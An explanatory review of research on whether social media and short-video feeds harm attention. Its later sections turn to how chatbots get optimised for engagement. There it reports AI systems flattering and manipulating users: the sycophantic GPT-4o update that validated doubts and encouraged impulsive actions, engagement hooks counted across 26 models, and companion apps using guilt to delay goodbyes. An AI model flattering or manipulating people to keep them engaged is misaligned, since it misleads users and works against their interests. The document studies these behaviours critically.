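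The gaps also don't grow in proportion to the hours. By age 13, the middle group spent 0.7 hours a day more on social media than the lightest group and recalled 1.38 fewer words. At that rate, the heaviest users, with three extra hours, would have recalled about 5.9 fewer words. They recalled only 1.90 fewer, and the upper end of the margin of error is 2.76. Perhaps most of the harm comes from the first half-hour of daily use. Or children who use social media at all may differ from those who don't in some way the researchers didn't measure.

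Adjusting for earlier scores reduces pre-existing differences but can't remove them entirely, because a single test measures ability imperfectly. If the heaviest users started 0.3 standard deviations behind, the test had a reliability of 0.7, and social media had no effect, the adjustment would remove 70% of the initial gap. The remaining 0.09 standard deviations, nearly half of the gap the researchers found, could look like an effect of social media.

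City Journal's *Social Media Hurts Kids' Brains. Or Maybe Not?* (2026) describes a stricter analysis of the same data by the blogger Jordan Lasker. Lasker compared siblings, who share a home and many family habits, and checked whether each child's scores fell when their own use rose. Most of the results were not statistically significant, but two of the comparisons within individual children pointed to harm. Lasker suggests these two may reflect changes affecting whole families.

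A non-significant result in a comparison of siblings weakens the case for an effect but doesn't disprove it. Siblings often spend similar amounts of time on social media, which leaves less difference to study, and errors in their reported hours matter more when the real differences are small. A modest effect may therefore not show up as significant.

This research provides little evidence about today's short-form video. The children reported their time on services such as Instagram, Facebook and Twitter, and the survey counted online videos, such as those on YouTube, separately. The two-year data end in 2020, the year Instagram Reels and YouTube Shorts launched. The figures could understate the harm if it comes from the fast pace of current feeds, and they might not apply to video feeds at all if the problem was messages and arguments with classmates.

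### Parents' ratings of inattention

Samson Nivins and colleagues followed 8,324 children from the same cohort for four years, using parents' ratings of attention and hyperactivity rather than tests. Karolinska Institutet's *Using social media may impair children's attention* (2025) reports that children who spent a lot of time on social media gradually developed more symptoms of inattention. The study found no such link for television, videos or video games. Hyperactive and impulsive behaviour did not increase.

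Neither family background nor genetic predisposition to ADHD explained the association. Children who already had symptoms of inattention did not go on to increase their social media use, which suggests that the use came first. Contemporary Pediatrics (2026) says the data indicated a causal effect, but that goes too far, because nobody assigned children to use social media, and something else could have changed in the lives of those who started using it heavily.

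Parents saw a decline, but the Flanker test showed no significant deficit. This may be because parents see a child doing homework next to a phone, while a psychologist tests the child on a short task without one. Torkel Klingberg, who worked on the study, suggests that children are distracted by messages and even by wondering whether one has arrived. A child distracted in this way could be inattentive all evening even if their ability to concentrate were undamaged. Parents may also be quicker to call a child inattentive if they disapprove of how often the child looks at a phone.

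The effect was small for the individual child, but a small shift in the average could affect many children. If the 5% with the most severe symptoms qualify for a diagnosis and everyone's symptoms rose by 0.1 standard deviations, about 6.1% would qualify, an increase of more than a fifth. In PsyPost's *Social media not gaming tied to rising attention problems in teens*, Klingberg and Nivins argue that social media may explain a substantial part of the rise in ADHD diagnoses over the past 15 years. This is possible only if the association is causal. Diagnoses also depend on awareness and on how doctors apply the criteria, so they can rise without a change in children's attention.

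### Early accounts and school results in Italy

*Does Early Access to Social Media Harm Later Learning?*, by the Italian sociologists Gui and Abbiati, compares children before and after they joined social media. In 2023 their team asked 5,227 students, aged about 15 or 16, when they had opened their first account, and linked the answers to the students' results in national tests, which Italian pupils take several times between second and tenth grade. The researchers compared students who had joined in sixth, seventh or eighth grade with similar students who had waited until ninth grade or later.

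Their method, difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed. Suppose both groups average 0 in fifth grade, and by eighth grade those who joined early have fallen to −0.1 while those who waited have risen to +0.1. The estimated effect of joining early is (−0.1 − 0) − (0.1 − 0) = −0.2. Any advantage that stays the same over the years, such as having better-educated parents, cancels out unless it also affects how fast children improve.

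Students who opened an account in sixth grade were about 0.2 standard deviations behind in both Italian and maths by eighth grade. By tenth grade the gap in Italian was about the same and the gap in maths had grown. Gui and Abbiati note that the effect was about as large as the gap in maths between boys and girls in their sample. They found no effect on English as a foreign language, perhaps because so much of what Italian teenagers watch online is in English.

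To check whether struggling pupils had joined earlier, the researchers compared scores from before anyone had an account. The two groups' scores had followed similar paths between second and fifth grade, which is evidence against simple reverse causation. But the researchers had chosen the groups to match in fifth grade, so only the second-grade scores provide an independent check. Differences between the families could also have emerged later. For example, parents who allow an account at 11 may become less strict about homework and bedtimes in the same year, as their child starts secondary school.

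Nearly every student had a smartphone by the time they joined social media, so the researchers can't separate the effects of social media from those of having a phone. Students also had to remember when they had opened an account several years earlier. Even so, this is stronger evidence of harm than the surveys of short-video addiction, because the outcome is a standard test and the researchers knew how students were doing before they joined. But the test measures learning, and a child can fall behind in maths without any loss of attention.

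### Does poor attention come first?

People who struggle to resist temptation will probably find it hard to close a video feed. *From attachment anxiety to short video addiction* argues in detail that people with weak attentional control struggle to turn away from something exciting towards work whose rewards come later. The paper also describes a possible vicious cycle, in which poor attention leads to compulsive viewing, which then makes attention worse. Boredom may be part of the process. In a survey of 563 Chinese students that Ebster and colleagues discuss, the data fitted a model in which inattentive students were more easily bored and therefore watched more compulsively.

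Studies that follow people over time have had mixed results. Thorell, Burén and colleagues (2022) reviewed 28 studies of gaming and social media in *Longitudinal associations between digital media use and ADHD symptoms in children and adolescents*. They found support for effects in both directions, from media use to ADHD symptoms and from symptoms to media use. Nivins and colleagues found that social media use preceded inattention, but did not find the reverse. Their participants were children, though, and parents control much of a ten-year-old's screen time. Inattentive adults can watch as much as they like, so reverse causation may matter more in the surveys of university students.

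The order of events is harder to establish for inhibitory control than for behaviour. In the adolescent cohort described in *Screen time, impulsivity, neuropsychological functions and their relationship to growth*, social media use came before a rise in impulsivity, and impulsivity came before symptoms of ADHD. But social media use was linked to inhibitory control only within the same year, so it is unclear whether the use or the poor inhibition came first.

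Reverse causation probably explains a good part of the −0.38 correlation, since it fits the finding that results were stronger for addiction and attachment than for time. It explains the Italian results less convincingly, because the two groups had similar scores before one of them joined.

### Sleep, family and other shared causes

A third factor, such as poor sleep, could make people both watch more short videos and concentrate less. But poor sleep would need implausibly strong links to both, it seems, to produce a correlation of −0.38 by itself: about 0.62 with viewing and −0.62 with attention, since the resulting correlation is the product of the two.

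Poor sleep could much more easily explain the gaps in the American cohort. The difference of 1.9 words between the heaviest and lightest users amounts to a correlation of only about −0.06. Poor sleep could produce this if its correlations were about 0.25 with heavier use and −0.25 with scores. Nagata and colleagues list sleep among the factors they did not adjust for. But adjusting for it could also be a mistake. If a child stays up until midnight because of a feed and can't concentrate the next day, the feed has caused harm through lost sleep, and the adjustment would hide a real effect. Researchers need to know whether the poor sleep began before the heavy use.

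Family life may also explain the link between short videos and poor attention. Ebster and colleagues describe a study of 1,052 Chinese primary pupils in which heavy scrolling by parents predicted children's poor attention slightly better than the children's own viewing time did (standardised coefficients of −0.092 and −0.071). A parent's viewing doesn't train the child's attention, but the parent may talk to the child less while watching, or may have passed on a tendency to be easily distracted. Nivins and colleagues adjusted for known genetic risk of ADHD, but such measures capture only part of what children inherit. Lasker compared siblings, which accounts for more of these family differences, and found little sign of an effect.

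### Less time for reading and homework

Viewing may also do harm by taking time away from practice. A child who spends an hour a day on social media instead of reading will meet fewer new words, and could fall behind in vocabulary even if their attention doesn't change. In an editorial on the *JAMA* letter, Sheri Madigan and colleagues noted that the largest differences were in skills that children build through learning, which would support this explanation. The lack of a significant deficit on the Flanker test is also consistent with it, as is the Italian finding on English, a subject that students may practise while they scroll.

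But the heaviest users' largest deficit was in remembering a sequence of pictures, which doesn't depend much on what children have read. Television and video games also take time from books, yet Nivins and colleagues found no link between either and inattention. So lost reading practice explains weaker vocabulary and school results better than it explains the inattention that parents reported.

Gui and Abbiati examined how opening social media accounts at a young age might affect learning. The strongest predictor they found was how often students used their phones at times such as study sessions, family meals and night-time. They take this as a sign that phones break up attention, but using a phone overnight also reduces sleep, and using one while studying also reduces practice.

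If lost practice is the main cause, the effect of spending an hour a day on social media should depend on what a child gave up for it. A child who used to spend that hour reading would fall behind, while one who used to watch television might not. To test this, researchers would need records of how children spend the whole day, including time away from screens.

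## What experiments find when people watch short videos or give them up

In an experiment, unlike a survey, researchers decide how much people watch. Some have shown people short videos for five to forty minutes and tested them straight afterwards. Others have asked people to give up a feed, its personalisation or their phone's internet connection for weeks.

### Forgetting a plan after ten minutes of TikTok

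The best-known experiment tests prospective memory, which is remembering to do something planned while busy with something else, such as posting a letter on the way to work. In *Short-Form Videos Degrade Our Capacity to Retain Intentions*, Chiossi, Haliburton and colleagues (2023) showed 60 German speakers strings of letters and asked them to press one key for real words and another for invented ones. If the word was German for "blue", "purple" or "green", they had to remember to press a special key for that colour instead. After 160 ordinary strings and 16 colour words, they took a ten-minute break and then repeated the task.

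Fifteen people scrolled their own TikTok feeds during the break. Of three other groups of 15, one scrolled their own Twitter feeds, one watched a single YouTube video picked from a list of ten, and one rested without a screen. The TikTok group responded correctly to 80% of the 16 colour words before the break and 49% after it, while the other groups' scores held steady. All four groups could tell real words from invented ones as well as before, so the TikTok users hadn't given up on the task as a whole.

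After the break, the TikTok group still remembered the plan about half the time. Chiossi and colleagues describe this as only slightly better than random guessing, which makes the result sound worse than it was. The keyboard had six working keys, so someone pressing at random would have been right about one time in six. Someone who had forgotten the plan altogether would have pressed the key for a real word and scored close to zero.

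The groups were also not fully random. The researchers wanted people to scroll a feed already personalised to them, so they randomly assigned each person either to rest or to the app that person used most. People who prefer TikTok may differ from people who prefer Twitter. After the break, accuracy was about 95% in the rest group, 98% in the Twitter group and 83% in the YouTube group. Since these scores had held steady, the TikTok group had probably started with lower accuracy than the rest and Twitter groups. A lower start doesn't explain why only the TikTok group got worse. But with 15 people in that group, the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 22 to 41 percentage points, and small experiments that reach publication tend to overstate their effects.

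Two later experiments found similar problems. One of them, *Context-switching in short-form videos* (Barton and Smyth, 2025), tested 45 people with a similar task and varied how quickly they could move from one video to the next. People who could switch as often as they liked got worse at remembering the plan, while those with limited switching got better. Barton and Smyth conclude that fast switching contributes to the decline. The comparison is good because both groups watched short videos. However, people who can swipe freely also see more videos and skip the dull ones, so they may have been more absorbed in what they watched.

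Zhai, Guo and Wang (2026), in *The Influence of Short-Video Usage on Prospective Memory*, found a smaller effect in 106 Chinese students. The students watched 40 minutes of either their usual short-video feed or long videos of their own choice. The researchers then told them to press the space bar when certain words appeared during another task. The short-video group remembered 47% of the time and the long-video group 62%. Because the instruction came after the videos, the short-video group must have been worse at taking it in or at watching for the words, rather than having forgotten it while viewing. Each student had only four chances to remember, so the gap amounts to about 0.6 of a key press per person.

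Zhai and colleagues expected to find attention residue, meaning thoughts about one activity that linger into the next. On this theory, videos should harm plans that require people to keep a lookout, such as watching for two particular words, but not plans with an obvious cue, such as any word in red. The harm was about the same for both, which counts against the theory. In a second experiment, 64 students had only one word to watch for, and the gap shrank from 15 points to 9 (51% against 60%) and was no longer significant. Zhai and colleagues infer that a single cue protects people, but the two gaps are too similar to support this with so few students.

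### Switching tasks and reading the news

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Swiping Disrupts Switching*, tested how well people prepare for a change of task. They randomly assigned 72 students to three groups of 24. For 30 minutes, one group swiped through TikTok-style clips, another watched a nature documentary, and the third sat quietly holding an object the size of a phone. Immediately afterwards, the students judged whether each digit in a series was odd or even, or whether it was above or below five. A triangle before each digit showed which judgement to make. In half the trials, the students had an extra half-second between the triangle and the digit to prepare.

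The groups did not differ significantly in overall performance, but they did in how much the extra half-second helped them. On trials where the task changed, it improved a combined score for speed and accuracy by 0.17 seconds in the documentary group and 0.21 seconds in the resting group, but it did not help the students who had watched clips. Luo and colleagues conclude that the clips temporarily disrupted preparation but left quick reactions intact.

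This is weak evidence. Nobody took the test before watching, so the groups may have differed already. The published statistics also appear to treat the three groups as the same 24 people tested three times, when they were 72 different people. A difference between separate groups has to be judged against how much individuals vary, so the reported significance (p = 0.011) is unreliable, though a corrected analysis might still find the effect.

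In an experiment described in a San Diego State University news release (SDSU, 2025), half of 242 students scrolled their TikTok feeds for five minutes before reading ten online news articles, and the other half read the articles without scrolling first. Eye tracking showed that the TikTok group's eyes moved faster across the text, which the researchers interpret as lower focus. But the TikTok group did not go back over the text noticeably more often, which people tend to do when they lose track of what they are reading, and the researchers did not test what anyone remembered. The students may have been skimming on purpose. The comparison group had no activity before reading, so five minutes of messages or card games might have had the same effect.

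A student project at the University of Michigan, *Social media and attention*, found no effect. Young adults watched TikTok for ten minutes, read a book or did neither, and were then tested on whether they noticed when an image stayed on screen slightly longer than the others. The groups' scores did not differ as the researchers had expected, and the TikTok group reported higher motivation throughout the task. A short symposium abstract can't outweigh the published experiments, but null results from small projects often go unpublished, so the published record may look more consistent than it should.

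All these experiments tested people within minutes of watching. None tested them again an hour later or the next morning, so we don't know how long any effect lasts.

### Clip length, swiping, personalisation and content

Chiossi and colleagues' TikTok and YouTube groups differed in at least four ways. The TikTok group watched shorter clips, had to keep deciding whether to swipe, saw what a recommender system had picked for them, and moved constantly between subjects. The YouTube group watched one video from the researchers' list. Any of these differences could have caused the result. The Twitter group also scrolled a feed that kept changing subject, but their memory did not suffer. Chiossi and colleagues therefore suspect that the harm comes from combining video with rapid switching, but say they don't know the mechanism.

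Other results also suggest that the rapid switching matters more than the personalisation. Luo and colleagues took their clips from the feeds of 65 other students, so if their effect is real, it doesn't depend on a recommender knowing the viewer. Petrova (2026), in *Neuroscientists shed light on the illusion of learning from short videos*, reports that people remembered less from a series of fragmented clips than from a slightly longer continuous video. That experiment tested memory for the videos rather than attention afterwards, but it also suggests that the format matters. If so, half an hour of short clips in random order might be as distracting as half an hour of TikTok, and engagement optimisation would then do harm mainly by keeping people watching for longer than they intended.

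To isolate the recommender's effect, researchers would have to give everyone the same app, pool of short clips, freedom to swipe and number of minutes. One group would see the clips ranked by predicted engagement, and the other would see them in random order. Both would take the same attention test before and after. The brain-scan experiment by Su and colleagues came close, but it didn't test later performance. Fixing the number of minutes would also leave out the extra time that a well-ranked feed keeps people watching, so researchers should repeat the experiment and let people stop when they like.

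### What happens when people turn personalisation off

In *The Impact of Algorithmic Recommendation on Time Preference*, Gong, Li and Zhang (2025) asked Chinese students to turn off recommendations in their short-video apps, for a single session in a laboratory and for four weeks in daily life. They measured patience through choices such as whether to take £10 today or £12 in a month. Turning recommendations off made people more patient, but the effect appeared only in men, which Gong and colleagues attribute to men's preference for more stimulating videos.

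Both groups in the laboratory used short-video apps for the same length of time, so the experiment is close to the comparison we need. Patience is different from attention, but someone who is less willing to wait for a reward may also give up sooner on a hard book. Gong and colleagues registered the study two years after it ended, so outsiders can't check whether they had always planned to analyse men and women separately.

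*Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) describes an experiment that measured cognitive ability. For four weeks, researchers paid some users of Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, to turn off its personalisation and others to stop using the app. Cognitive ability did not change in either group. The people who had turned off personalisation used Douyin less after the four weeks and said they worked or studied more efficiently. Those who had given up the app returned to their usual habits and reported worse mental health.

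The null result on cognitive ability is not very informative. *A Field Experiment on Douyin Usage* (Gao, 2022), a registry entry that appears to describe the same experiment, lists a planned 75 people per group. With groups of that size, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.46 standard deviations and would usually miss a difference half that size. The planned score also combined attention with working memory and reasoning puzzles, so a change in attention alone could have gone unnoticed.

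*What TikTok Personalization Reveals About Human-AI Interaction* (Masciantonio and Gugushvili, 2025) reports a two-week experiment with 612 people in the European Union. Turning off TikTok's personalisation reduced problematic use but had no measurable effect on mental health. The experiment covered well-being and political attitudes, not attention.

A feed without personalisation may still be tuned for engagement, for example by showing everyone the clips that most people watch longest. These experiments therefore test the effect of giving a recommender less data about the user, and they could underestimate the full effect of engagement optimisation.

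Larger trials could provide better evidence. *A Field Experiment on Douyin (TikTok)* (Gao, 2025) registers a new version of the Douyin experiment with 750 planned participants, enough to detect a difference of about 0.25 standard deviations. The analysis plan, *Algorithmic Personalization and Digital Addiction* (Gao, Gao and colleagues), has one group log out and use Douyin only as guests, and a program checks eight times a day whether they have logged in. Everyone takes a Stroop test and solves reasoning puzzles before and after the four weeks, but neither task tests sustained attention.

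*The impact of algorithm and digital addiction on human capital accumulation* (Gong and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that could separate the effect of the recommender from that of time spent on the apps. The researchers planned to assign about 900 undergraduates to have recommendations turned off, a time limit on the apps, both or neither, for four weeks before their exams. The outcomes include grades and attention in class. The registry entries for this trial and the larger Douyin experiment don't include results.

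### Two weeks without mobile internet

The best evidence that sustained attention can improve comes from *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention* (Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 467 iPhone users in the United States and Canada who agreed to install an app that blocked all internet access on their phones, not just feeds, for two weeks. Participants could still call, text and go online on a laptop or tablet. About half, chosen at random, began the block immediately, and the others began two weeks later.

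Everyone took a five-minute version of the test with fading photographs of cities and mountains, which gives a d′ score:

| | Start | After two weeks | After four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blocked in weeks 1 and 2** | | | |
| Screen time (minutes a day) | 314 | 161 | 265 |
| Attention (d′) | 2.75 | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| **Blocked in weeks 3 and 4** | | | |
| Screen time (minutes a day) | 336 | 322 | 190 |
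| Attention (d′) | 2.85 | 2.81 | 3.00 |

Attention improved in both groups during the block but not while the second group was waiting, so practice at the test is an unlikely explanation. The effect size was 0.24 in the first group and 0.28 in the second, so the average gain was about a quarter of the standard deviation of people's individual changes. Castelo and colleagues say the gain is about as large as ten years of age-related decline, though attention declines slowly with age. In the first two weeks, 59% of the people with the block improved, compared with 46% of those who were waiting, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

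Most participants did not keep to the block. Of the 467, 266 set it up and 119 (about a quarter) kept it active for at least ten of the 14 days, the researchers' standard for compliance. The main analysis includes people whether or not they complied, which avoids comparing the most disciplined members of one group with everyone in the other. But it includes only those who completed all three rounds, 244 people for the attention test. Those who finished had started with better attention and mental health than those who left, so the result may not apply to people with the poorest attention or mental health.

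The effect on attention was barely larger among those who complied (0.26) than among everyone in the analysis (0.23). This is a little surprising if the block caused the gain, but most of the others who finished had also set up the block and may have kept it on some of the time.

Participants' expectations are a greater concern. They knew that the study was about smartphones and well-being, and 83% were clearly motivated to reduce their phone use. The waiting group also reported fewer lapses of attention after two weeks, although they still had mobile internet and their test scores hadn't risen. Expecting to improve, or just thinking about their phone use, may have changed how they answered. Believing that they concentrate better wouldn't by itself raise people's test scores, but those who have just gone two weeks without mobile internet may want to see a benefit and try harder on the test.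 To rule this out, the researchers would need to have the comparison group make some other change that people expect to help.

After the block ended, the first group's screen time rose again but was still 49 minutes a day lower than at the start. Their attention score fell from 2.91 to 2.85, which was not a significant change. Castelo and colleagues report that well-being and mental health were still significantly above their starting levels, but do not report the same for attention. Any benefit that remained may have depended on people still using their phones less. The experiment ended two weeks after the first group's block, so it can't show whether the benefit lasted longer.

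It is also unclear why attention improved. During the block, people slept slightly more and spent more time outdoors, exercising, and seeing friends. These changes helped explain the gains in well-being, but none explained a significant part of the gain in attention. Castelo and colleagues suggest that without a constant source of distraction, people may get more practice at focusing on one thing.

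The experiment tested the effect of having the internet on a phone, not the effect of engagement optimisation. The block removed TikTok and Instagram, but also email, maps, news sites and banking apps. Work email alone might interrupt someone fifty times a day, even though nobody designed it to hold their attention. Participants could also still watch a ranked video feed on a laptop. To test engagement optimisation, the researchers would need to leave the internet connected and change only how the apps rank and present content.

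### Text messages to parents in rural China

A trial in Xinshao, a rural county in Hunan province, tested whether informing parents would reduce their children's viewing (Wu, 2025, *Parental Information Intervention and Children's Short-Form Video Consumption*). It enrolled 5,548 pupils aged about 9 to 11 at ten schools, and 5,231 completed the follow-up. From February to June 2024, the local education bureau sent parents two text messages a month.

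The researchers randomly assigned families to four groups. Parents in the control group received only their child's reported viewing time. The second group also learned that short videos are associated with a decline in attention. The third also received figures, including that each extra ten minutes of viewing was associated with 0.4% lower attention. The fourth also learned that children who watched short videos scored 2.4 points lower in Chinese and maths. Separately, some parents of heavier viewers learned how their child compared with the typical child. The researchers then measured viewing time, test scores and attention, using pupils' own reports and the Schulte grid.

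The registry entry gives no results. Wu registered the trial in October 2025, more than a year after it ended, so the entry can't prove which outcomes the researchers chose in advance.

An effect on attention may be hard to detect in the trial, even with thousands of pupils, because the median child watched only 15 minutes a day. If the messages halved that, and if the figure of 0.4% for ten minutes is causal, the child's attention would improve by 0.3%. Any sizeable benefit would have to come from the few children who watched far more. The messages might also lead parents to supervise homework or enforce an earlier bedtime. Better scores would then show that the advice worked, but not that it worked by reducing the time children spent watching videos.

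### Which of the three claims the experiments support

The best-supported claim is that feeds take up time people would rather spend on other things. Meta's experiments showed that ranking increases use, and Allcott and colleagues found that people willingly set limits and would pay to keep them. In the first Douyin experiment, people continued to use the app less even after they could turn personalisation back on. They may have decided they preferred it that way, or the feed may have become duller because the recommender lacked a month of data on their behaviour. The larger trial's survey covers this second possibility.

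Some evidence also suggests a brief after-effect. Three teams found that people were worse at remembering a plan in the minutes after watching short videos, although the experiments were small and the effect varied widely. The evidence that short videos impair task-switching or reading is weaker. These findings do not show that people stay distracted for the rest of the evening, or that a personalised feed is worse than any other stream of short clips.

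No experiment has shown a lasting loss. Castelo and colleagues' results suggest that if mobile internet had weakened people's attention, at least part of the damage was reversible within two weeks. The four-week Douyin experiment found no change in cognitive ability, which is mild evidence against a large loss that recovers quickly once people stop. It provides little evidence about a loss that builds up over years or takes longer than a month to reverse.

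## How chatbots come to be optimised for engagement

A chatbot writes a new reply each time instead of choosing from existing clips as a feed does, so there is usually nothing to rank. Engagement can still affect its replies, because companies use records of how people react to train a model, decide which version to release, and write its instructions.

### Ratings, live tests and instructions

Training starts with a model that has learned to predict text. Developers fine-tune it on examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system grades them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Part of the grade often comes from a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people prefer. Typically, people compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns scores that fit their choices:

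probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If response A scores 2 and response B scores 1, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. The scores don't show whether people prefer A because it is correct, because it is clearer, or because it agrees with them.

A rating records whether someone liked an answer, not how much they use the product, so it isn't strictly a measure of engagement. Companies can optimise for engagement more directly through A/B tests, which can compare return visits and other behaviour as well as ratings. A company that releases a version because people come back to it more is optimising for engagement, even if the training never used data on return visits.

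A company can also change a chatbot without retraining it by editing the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. An instruction to end every answer with a question would probably lengthen many conversations. Features such as memory of past chats can bring users back, though memory also saves them from repeating themselves.

### How approval can change which answer wins

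Suppose our buyer tells the chatbot they are excited about the £35 train card, and mentions that one of their four trips leaves at eight in the morning. A candid answer explains that the card doesn't cover that train and so would cost more than it saves. A flattering answer calls the card a smart choice and mentions the rush-hour restriction only in passing. The developer scores each answer with this formula:

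reward = quality + w × predicted approval

Quality covers accuracy and helpfulness, and w is the weight on approval. With made-up scores, the results are:

| Answer | Quality | Predicted approval | Reward if w = 0.5 | Reward if w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.40 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.50 |

The candid answer scores higher at the lower weight and the flattering one at the higher weight. They tie at w = 0.75, where the flattering answer's lead of 0.4 in approval, multiplied by w, equals its deficit of 0.3 in quality. Above that weight, training pushes the model towards flattery, although the developer still values quality as much as before.

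Setting w to zero isn't obviously better, because users sometimes notice mistakes that the quality score misses, and their complaints can be used to correct the model. But users press the same button whether an answer is wrong or just unwelcome.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

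Return visits mattered when OpenAI chose which version of ChatGPT to release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that the company narrowed many candidates to a handful and tested these on some of its users. The clear favourite was a version known internally as HH, and four employees said that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

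The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought a model called HH seemed off. One member said it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with exaggerated language. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The company had to weigh good results on the tests it did run against the doubts of a few experts, and it released the model.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users quickly complained about absurd flattery. One jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the chatbot, which took about a day.

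The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, although some felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy before the release. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became part of the formal review.

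It is also unclear how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later attributed the problem to several changes, in what it called an early assessment. The version it restored, known as GG, also seems to have been sycophantic, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. If so, the signal added in April can't be the whole explanation.

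The case shows that people can prefer a chatbot in a test, and return to it more often, even as it gets worse in a way its makers consider serious. Someone may enjoy a compliment on one answer but tire of compliments after fifty. But the loudest complaints may have come from unusual users, so we can't infer that most people disliked HH.

### OpenAI's goal of more daily users

OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. Long-term satisfaction could match what people would want after thinking it over better than a quick rating does. But if OpenAI measures satisfaction by whether people still use ChatGPT a month later, it is measuring engagement.

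In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users found it cold. In October, according to four employees, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. Turley's message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

This is good evidence that OpenAI wanted more engagement, but not that it tuned the model's answers to get it. The company could also attract daily users by making ChatGPT faster, fixing faults or advertising. OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company pays attention to whether people return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. The company calls its aim "healthy engagement".

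OpenAI promised in January 2026 not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. It could keep that promise and still set a goal for the number of daily users, or choose a version of the model because it brings more people back.

### How Meta predicts which version people will return to

In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (September 2026), Li, Nath and colleagues at Meta describe this kind of selection in much more detail. They wanted to predict how an A/B test would turn out before showing a new version to any users, because live tests of their assistant take seven days and the company can't run enough of them to compare every candidate.

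The method starts with 4,832 fixed examples, mostly from the middle of real conversations. Each candidate version writes the next reply. A classifier estimates how likely the user would be to start a new session within six hours, based on what users did after earlier replies. The researchers average these estimates and compare the candidate's average with the current version's. A formula then predicts the change in engagement over a seven-day live test from this difference and three other features, including whether one version belongs to a more capable class of model.

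The researchers then applied the formula, unchanged, to 113 comparisons from eight later experiments. It made 75 definite predictions, of which 58 were correct. In the other 17, the live test found no clear effect, so the formula never predicted a rise where there was a clear fall, or the reverse.

The six-hour score was much less accurate by itself. Of its 72 definite predictions, 24 were correct and 31 pointed the wrong way. All 31 of these came from comparisons between models of different capability. Perhaps a better answer gives people less reason to return that afternoon but more reason to use the assistant again that week. The paper doesn't test this explanation, but the result shows that two measures of engagement can conflict.

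Meta uses the predictions to decide which training checkpoints (saved stages of a model) to test live and which system prompts to promote. Most of these choices are between models of similar capability, where the full formula was hardly better than the six-hour score. In such cases, 25 of the formula's 42 definite predictions were right, compared with 23 of 40 for the score.

Li and colleagues warn that engagement is not the same as user welfare. Tuning a system for engagement can reward unnecessarily long interactions, and the six-hour measure doesn't show whether someone came back because the assistant had helped or because it hadn't. They therefore want the predictions to inform human review and never to determine a launch. Users may still never see a helpful version if its low predicted engagement keeps it out of live testing. The researchers recommend that people review the lowest-ranked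 candidates instead of rejecting them automatically.

The paper shows that Meta uses predicted engagement to help decide which versions of its chatbot to test, so predicted engagement can influence the chatbot even when the training reward contains no measure of use. The paper doesn't say that Meta trains its model directly on the six-hour score.

### How often models add engagement hooks

Outsiders can rarely see a company's rewards or test results, but they can examine what its models write. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 969 opening messages to a chatbot. About a third were real messages from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and the rest were real messages rewritten by AI models. Another AI model judged each reply against rules about flattery, pretending to be human, engagement hooks and similar behaviour.

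Overall, the models broke between 13.8% and 67.3% of the rules the researchers checked. Grok 4.7, released in September 2026, did best, and Grok 3, an earlier model from the same company, did worst. So a company can greatly reduce this behaviour, although the evaluation doesn't show how.

The figures for hooks are less certain. Claude Opus 4.6 found hooks in 49.3% of the replies checked for them, and GPT-5.4 in 79.3% of the same replies. The lower figure is more credible, because on a small sample Claude agreed with human judges 82.5% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 57.5%. Small changes in a user's wording also altered Claude's verdict on hooks in 14 of 36 comparisons.

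It can be hard to say what counts as a hook. If the chatbot tells our buyer that the card saves £5 and offers to check the rush-hour rules, the offer prolongs the conversation but could also prevent a mistake.

Even the lower figure doesn't mean that half of ordinary replies contain hooks, because Huang and colleagues chose messages that had already led at least one of a few older models to break the rule in question. They also tested the models without a system prompt, so the results may not match what people see in the finished products. It is also impossible to tell from a hook alone why the model produced it. The model may have learned it from rewards for approval, a company's deliberate choice, or imitating human conversation.

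### What happens when a chatbot resists a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied apps that offer friendship or romance with a chatbot. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging a few messages with each app and then saying goodbye. Across five popular apps, 37.4% of the 1,000 replies used guilt, curiosity or another emotional tactic to delay the user's departure. The figure ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. A sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, never did this in 200 tests.

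This audit shows that the apps behaved this way, but not that their makers tuned them to do so or that real users stayed longer.

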